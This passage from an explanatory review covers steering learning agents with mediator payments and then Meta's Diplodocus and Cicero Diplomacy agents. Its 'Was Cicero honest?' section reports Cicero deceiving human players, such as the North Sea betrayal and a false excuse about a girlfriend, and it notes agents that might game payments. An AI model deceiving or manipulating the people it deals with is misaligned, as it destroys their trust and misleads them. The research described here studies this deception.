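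The tests are more encouraging. Zhang and colleagues steered learners that used CFR+, an algorithm developed for solving poker. The games were three-player Kuhn poker (a tiny version of poker), Sheriff, Battleship and the ridesharing game. They computed each target in advance, made no payments for the first ten rounds, and adjusted α based on how far the players were from the target. In most cases a fixed P of 8 or less brought the learners exactly to the target in a finite number of rounds. Larger payments worked faster but cost more. However, the tests used only one well-behaved algorithm, while the theorems also cover worst-case learners.

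### Learning what the players want

A mediator rarely knows everyone's payoffs. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) removes the assumption that the mediator knows them, for games that fit in a table. Farina is not an author of this paper, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026.

Raising the payment for an action until the agent switches to it can fail, because a no-regret learner responds to its whole history. If an agent has earned 1,000 points more than any fixed action would have, it can play almost anything for a long time before it has any regret.

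The paper's method uses payments to make the agent's actions equally valuable. Suppose an agent has two actions, worth 0.8 and 0.3, and the mediator divides 2 points of payment between them, starting with 1 each. Whenever the agent plays an action, the mediator moves a little of that action's payment to the other. The payments average about 0.75 and 1.25, which brings the total value of each action to about 1.55. The difference between the payments, 0.5, equals the difference between the payoffs. The mediator therefore learns this difference without learning the payoffs themselves, which is enough because the agent's incentives depend only on the difference.

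With several agents, the mediator studies one at a time while paying the others to play fixed actions, and repeats this for every combination of the others' actions. It sends signals to mark which agent it is studying. Each agent must have no regret for each signal separately, so that earlier rounds do not distort the result.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues also change the mediator's goal to maximising its own utility minus its payments, and allow it to keep paying indefinitely if the result is worth the money. The mediator can therefore buy cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but it may not gain by doing so. With the payoffs from the previous section, mutual cooperation raises the players' total from 2 to 4 and costs 2 in payments, so a mediator that values only that total breaks even.

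The 2024 steering paper left open the case of tree games in which the mediator sees only actual play and has to work out the target as it goes. Yorulmaz and Başar solved this case in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (November 2026), for a mediator that doesn't know the players' payoffs either. The mediator spends some rounds testing how players respond to payments, about 3% of them over a million rounds, and the rest steering players with its latest estimates. Over T rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors, average payments shrink as T^(−1/8) and the distance from the target as T^(−1/4), the same rates as when the mediator knows the payoffs and the target.

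The result depends on the strong assumption that players learn separately in each "context", a label the mediator attaches to rounds of play. Each test gets a new context, and the steering rounds share one of their own. A real agent might carry over what it learned in one context to another, and Yorulmaz and Başar name weakening this assumption as an important next step. The number of tests can also grow exponentially with the size of the game, because the mediator goes through every combination of complete plans. The experiments used only a Stag Hunt and two-player Kuhn poker. In the Stag Hunt, the players learned to follow the advice almost immediately, while it was still close to random, and the advice took longer to become good.

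### Not knowing how the players learn

The no-regret assumption covers many learning algorithms but excludes some plausible learners. Huang, Thoma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty*, point out that avoiding regret usually requires tracking the whole history, while people tend to overweight recent experience. They study agents whose next strategy depends only on their current strategy and the rewards on offer. The mediator has a list of possible learning rules, one of which is correct, and only one chance to steer the real agents.

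In one test, two agents played a Stag Hunt for 500 steps, and the mediator did not know whether they were fast or slow learners. When the agents were slow, a payment plan designed for fast learners reached the target only 13% of the time. An adaptive plan, in which the mediator updated its beliefs about the agents while watching them play, reached it 87% of the time. A plan designed for slow learners reached it 99% of the time, for about the same cost as the adaptive plan. But it overpaid fast learners, with a total cost of 8.2 compared with 6.1 for the adaptive plan. If missing the target is much worse than overspending, the plan for slow learners may be the better choice.

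Another test included "avaricious" agents, which slow down their learning when payments are high and so collect more of them. The mediator could identify these agents after about 30 steps if it chose payments to expose them, but needed more than 300 with random payments. However, the list of possible types included avaricious agents from the start. A capable agent that realised it was being steered might hold out for more payments in a way that was not on the list.

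A player inside the game can also try to influence how the others learn, which researchers call opponent shaping. This player has a stake in the outcome and uses its own moves instead of payments. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) studies a player that wants to do as well as it would by committing to a strategy first and having the other player respond. If the first player doesn't know the other's payoffs, no method works against every no-regret learner, because the learner can behave as if it had different payoffs. Steering becomes possible if the player knows enough about the learning rule, and the paper gives two examples. A mediator that can make payments can learn the payoffs of any no-regret learner, so it doesn't need to know as much about the agents beforehand.

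### Do language models behave like no-regret learners?

The answer matters because many of the agents a mediator might steer will be language models. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024) tested them on standard online learning problems and on repeated games, some well-known and some randomly generated. Their regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds in the games and in most of the learning problems.

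These results are encouraging but fall short of what the theorems require. The tests focused on the easiest kind of feedback, in which the agent learns what every action would have earned. The models are now old. The mediator also needs a guaranteed limit on regret to set its payments, and low regret in most tests doesn't provide one. If the mediator sets the limit too low, its bounds no longer hold.

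Scale is another mismatch, because a language model agent usually has fixed weights and learns only from its context or memory, so it may never play anything like a million comparable rounds. But it could respond to a written promise of payment in the first round, whereas a simple learner has to discover by trial and error that Stag now pays more. The success of contracts in CoopEval suggests that many models would respond to such a promise, although there the players paid one another. For such agents, the design of the payments may be more useful than the theorems about learning.

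### Who controls the mediator

Like the 2023 algorithm, steering works for any objective. Zhang and colleagues' proof that a mediator needs to give advice uses a mediator who wants to minimise the players' welfare. They chose this for convenience, and note that the proof would also work with a well-meaning mediator if a third party lost 10 points whenever the two players matched. In their poker tests, they steered players toward the best equilibrium for Player 1, in a game where one player's gains are the others' losses.

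In the Stag Hunt, a mediator could do harm with small payments. Suppose the hunters already cooperate, and the mediator offers α for Hare, plus 1 if the other hunter chooses Stag. If the other hunter chooses Stag, Hare now gives 1.5 + α and Stag gives 1. If the other hunter chooses Hare, Hare gives 0.5 + α and Stag gives 0. Hare is therefore strictly dominant, and both hunters end up with 0.5 + α, although they would each get 1 if both ignored the offer. The payments turn the Stag Hunt into a Prisoner's Dilemma. By the earlier bounds, over 100 million rounds the mediator would pay each hunter at most 0.06 per round on average, while each hunter would lose nearly half a point per round.

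The players are partly protected because the mediator cannot fine them and, with small payments, cannot hold them at an outcome that is not an equilibrium of the original game. But it can still choose the worst equilibrium, and the players may not notice, because a no-regret learner responds to the payoffs it receives and does not need to know where they come from.

The most likely mediator is a platform that hosts the agents, since it can already see what they do and handle their payments. But it has interests, such as fees, that the agents' users may not share. A regulator might have better aims but would probably see less of the play. The theorems also assume only one mediator. If a competitor began paying the agents too, the first mediator would no longer know the game it was steering, and its guarantees would not apply.

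## Cicero and negotiating agents that play like people

Mediators and payments change the game that players face. Farina has also worked on agents that people can cooperate with directly. Such an agent has to predict what people will do, and an equilibrium strategy doesn't provide that prediction.

### Why self-play can fail with people

Many of the strongest game-playing programs learn by playing a huge number of games against copies of themselves, a method called self-play. This works well in two-player zero-sum games such as chess, because an equilibrium strategy in a balanced game does not lose on average against any opponent.

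There is no such guarantee in games that reward cooperation. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road, and each gets 1 if both keep right or both keep left, and 0 otherwise. Both conventions are equilibria, and copies of an agent that learn together may settle on either. If they settle on left while 90% of people keep right, the agent gets 1 with its copies but only 0.1 on average with people. More self-play would not help, because both conventions score the same in self-play.

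The board game Diplomacy is a hard test of this problem. Seven players, each representing a European power before the First World War, compete for 34 supply centres, and a player who controls 18 wins. Each turn, the players negotiate privately in pairs and then reveal their moves simultaneously. Units can support another player's attack, so players need allies, but promises are not binding and only one player can win outright. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk and must infer one another's intentions from their moves.

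An earlier Meta agent, DORA, learned no-press Diplomacy entirely by self-play. It was superhuman in a two-player version. In the full game, it played well with copies of itself and poorly with other agents.

### Planning that stays close to human play

The obvious alternative is to train a neural network to imitate human moves. Such a network predicts people well but often plays worse than they do. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) combined imitation with planning in an algorithm called piKL. Farina was mainly responsible for formulating the version for games with simultaneous moves, and he did all the theory in the paper.

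This approach, human-regularized planning, gives each player a score of

(expected payoff) − λ × (distance from the human model).

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The number λ sets the price of departing from human habits. If τ(a) is the probability that a person would choose action a, and Q(a) is the action's expected payoff, the best compromise is to choose each action with probability proportional to

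τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ).

Suppose people choose the first of two actions 90% of the time, even though its payoff is 0 and the second action's is 1. At λ = 10, the agent chooses the second action about 11% of the time, close to people's 10%. It does so 23% of the time at λ = 1, half the time at λ ≈ 0.46, and 94% of the time at λ = 0.2.

The payoffs depend on what the other players do, so piKL works in rounds. In each round, it computes every player's best compromise given its current predictions of the others, then averages the result into those predictions. On the narrow road, with λ = 1, the human model moves both drivers toward the keep-right equilibrium, and they end up keeping right about 96% of the time.

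The algorithm may not select a good equilibrium. In the Stag Hunt, if people choose Stag only 20% of the time, Stag is initially worth 0.2 and Hare 0.5. Hare is both the more common choice and the one with the higher payoff, so the algorithm moves further towards the worse equilibrium.

Jacob and colleagues proved that piKL is a no-regret algorithm for the penalised score. They tested it in no-press Diplomacy against six copies of an agent that imitated people. With λ = 0.1, it predicted human moves about as well as imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much. With a weaker penalty, λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% more against these opponents than planning without the penalty, and also predicted human moves better.

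### The no-press trial

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) built the agent Diplodocus using a version of piKL, as described in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. Diplodocus treats the other players as a mixture of types with different values of λ and uses a low λ for its own moves. It therefore predicts human-like play from others while playing more strongly itself. The team also used piKL during self-play, so the agent learned how good a position is when human-like players continue from it. Farina contributed mainly to the theory and the planning algorithm.

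The team tested two versions of Diplodocus and two other agents in 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that an AI was playing but not which player it was. An equal share of the score would be about 14%.

| Agent | Average score (± one standard error) | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
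| BRBot, trained to beat an imitation of people | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA, trained by self-play alone | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

The error margins are too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people, or even than BRBot. Its lead over DORA is clearer and supports the argument that self-play alone is not enough. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which. Each picked a Diplodocus agent as the strongest, and a Diplodocus agent as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

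Diplodocus still played unconventionally despite regularization. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which collects professional players' views of the agents, describes a game in which Diplodocus entered an Austrian home centre early. Players often see this as an act of war, but Diplodocus finished in an extremely strong position.

### How Cicero planned and talked

Cicero, which Meta announced in November 2022, played the full game of Diplomacy, including negotiation. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes how Cicero combined piKL with a 2.7-billion-parameter language model trained on messages from about 40,000 human games.

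Cicero first predicted everyone's moves from the board and its conversations, then refined the predictions with piKL, which protected it from manipulation. Meta AI (2022) gives the example of a player who writes, "I'm glad we agreed that you will move your unit out of Paris!" In human games, such messages usually follow a real agreement, so an agent that only imitates people might leave Paris even if doing so was a blunder. With piKL, the expected loss from leaving counts against the move.

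The planner then passed the language model an "intent", made up of Cicero's own planned move and a move for the recipient. The planner picked the recipient's move that was best for Cicero from those the recipient was likely to make. The language model wrote messages to fit the intent, and the planner revised its plan whenever Cicero sent or received a message. Experts judged 93% of unfiltered messages consistent with Cicero's plan, compared with 76% for a language model that had neither the intent nor the state of the board.

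Several filters then removed bad messages. A group of 16 classifiers caught 83% of nonsense messages in a small test. Another filter rejected messages that did not match the intent. A third estimated how each message would change the other players' behaviour and rejected messages that would lower Cicero's expected score, such as one warning a neighbour that Cicero was about to attack.

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, with five minutes of negotiation per turn. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game, and second of the 19 who played at least five. The website told users that the site had taken part in AI research, but the players did not know that these games included an AI. After a game, one player mentioned being suspicious of one of Cicero's accounts.

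Farina is one of the paper's 26 authors but is not listed as an equal contributor. His clearest contribution to Cicero is piKL. In 2026 he told MIT News that the team designed Cicero not to agree to an alliance against its own interest, and that it could tell when a player was probably lying because keeping the promise would go against that player's incentives. Cicero's planner did this during play by giving less weight to promises that the other player would lose by keeping, without a separate lie detector.

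### Was Cicero honest?

Bakhtin and colleagues say they controlled Cicero's dialogue so that it would be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Andrew Goff, a professional player on the team, defended this account in Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie*. He said Cicero performed better when it did not lie, and that it usually answered specific questions honestly but learned not to volunteer information.

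In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) examined the game records and called Cicero "an expert liar". In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England it would help if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that this was premeditated and not a change of plan, because the agreement with Germany came first. In another game, Cicero attacked Russia after making a non-aggression agreement. Cicero also explained a ten-minute technical failure by telling a player it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

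Meta did not contest the claim of deception when the news agency AFP asked about it, according to Inquirer's *AI is already deceiving us, experts warn*. It replied that Cicero was purely a research project and that its models could only play Diplomacy.

The two sides use different standards. Park and colleagues define deception as systematically producing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, whether or not the system has beliefs or goals of its own. The North Sea messages are strong evidence of deception by that definition. Meta's method had the narrower aim of making each message match the move Cicero planned for the current turn when it sent the message.

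That method allowed deception in several ways. Cicero could change its plan after making a promise. Its intents for later turns came from a model that imitated people, so its promises about those turns reflected what a person might do rather than what Cicero would later choose. The filter for messages that would hurt Cicero's position could also hide a planned attack from its target. However, Cicero considered dialogue only in terms of the current turn's moves, so it probably did not plan deceptions over several turns. The girlfriend message was unrelated to moves and was more likely an imitation of human small talk.

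Park and colleagues' examples show that Cicero misled people, but not how often. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues tried to measure this in 24 games with 69 human players in total. Their software flagged broken commitments in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people, 1.2% of people's messages to Cicero and 1.5% of people's messages to one another. But only about half of the flags in a test sample were correct, and the software missed betrayals of a general alliance because it checked promises about particular moves.

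The players themselves marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from people. This is weak evidence about Cicero's honesty, because the players were poor at spotting lies. Of the 2,276 messages between people, they correctly identified only five as lies. They also knew that they were playing against an AI, and said that they lied in about 5% of their messages to Cicero and 2% of their messages to people.

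### Did Cicero win by talking?

Meta AI announced that players often preferred working with Cicero to working with people. Wongkamjan and colleagues doubted that negotiating skill explained Cicero's results, because the original trial measured only how well it scored. In their own games, Cicero won 20 of 24. Copies of Cicero filled 99 of the 168 seats, so Cicero would have won about 14 games if all the players had been equally good. With each of the seven powers, Cicero also finished with more supply centres on average than people did.

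Cicero was much less persuasive than human players. The researchers asked people for their planned moves before each negotiation, and counted a suggestion as persuasive if the recipient adopted a move that had not been in the plan. Cicero's suggestions to people succeeded 10.9% of the time, compared with 21.1% for people's suggestions to each other.

The team also ran 180 games among seven copies of Cicero, only three of which could send messages. The most useful form of communication gained those three about 0.2 supply centres over random messages, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8 supply centres.

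These results support the view that Cicero won mainly through strategy, but they do not show that its messages were useless with people. Copies of Cicero already predict one another well, so messages between them matter less. Players who know that an AI is present may also resist its suggestions, whereas those in Meta's trial had no particular reason to. A direct test would compare Cicero with and without messages in games against people who do not know which version they face.

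### Language models that negotiate

Newer agents often need no special training on Diplomacy. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) introduced software that lets ordinary language models play the full game, and found that larger models played best. In *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), seven copies of Claude Opus 4.6 play a variant set in ancient China, each with a persona based on historical texts. Such models have learned many human conventions from text, but no explicit penalty like piKL's keeps their moves close to human play.

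Researchers have also begun to study the negotiations themselves, as Wongkamjan and colleagues recommended. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) uses a language model to label the tactics in messages, then examines how those tactics relate to success and how far language models differ from people.

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) studies a simpler kind of negotiation, in which two agents exchange one short, nonbinding message before each round of a repeated game. The main finding is that this exchange makes their play more stable, but not necessarily more cooperative, since mutual defection can be stable too.

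*TradeWar* (2026), a benchmark for trade negotiation between language models, cites Cicero as earlier work and warns that better strategic persuasion could be misused in economic or diplomatic negotiations.

Cicero is cited as a warning mainly in research on AI deception. Park and colleagues use it to argue for strict risk assessments of systems that can deceive, and for "bot-or-not" laws that would require AI systems to identify themselves. Such a law would have changed Cicero's trial, because its opponents did not know they were negotiating with an AI.

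Cooperative AI researchers have made less use of this work, and Hammond and colleagues and CoopEval only cite it. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (2022), which takes a different approach to Diplomacy, is closer to their interest in commitment. It gave no-press agents a way to negotiate joint plans as binding contracts and examined what makes communication between agents trustworthy. Cicero, by contrast, made promises that neither it nor the people it played with could make binding.

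### Regularization applied to language

Farina and his co-authors later applied the same idea to language, where the problem of arbitrary conventions is even clearer because two agents that learn to communicate only with each other could use any word for anything.

*The Consensus Game* (Jacob, Shen and colleagues, 2023) used regularization to improve a language model's answers without further training. A model can produce an answer or judge whether a given answer is correct, and the two methods often disagree. In the game, a generator chooses an answer to signal whether that answer is correct, and a discriminator tries to read the signal. If they were rewarded only for agreeing, they could succeed by treating every false answer as correct. Regularization keeps both close to the model's original judgements, which steers them toward answers that both methods support. On several benchmarks,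 LLaMA-7B with this procedure beat the much larger LLaMA-65B and PaLM-540B, all now old models.

In *Regularized Conventions*, Jacob, Farina and Andreas (2023) used a similar game to model how people understand more than words literally mean. For example, "Some of the guests left" usually implies that others stayed. Speakers and listeners in the model look for a convention that communicates well but stays close to the words' default meanings. Across several datasets of human judgements, the model's predictions were as good as or better than those of standard models, including the "rational speech act" approach, in which speakers and listeners reason about each other.

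The players in both language games want to understand each other, so the two papers address miscoordination rather than conflicts of interest like those in Diplomacy.
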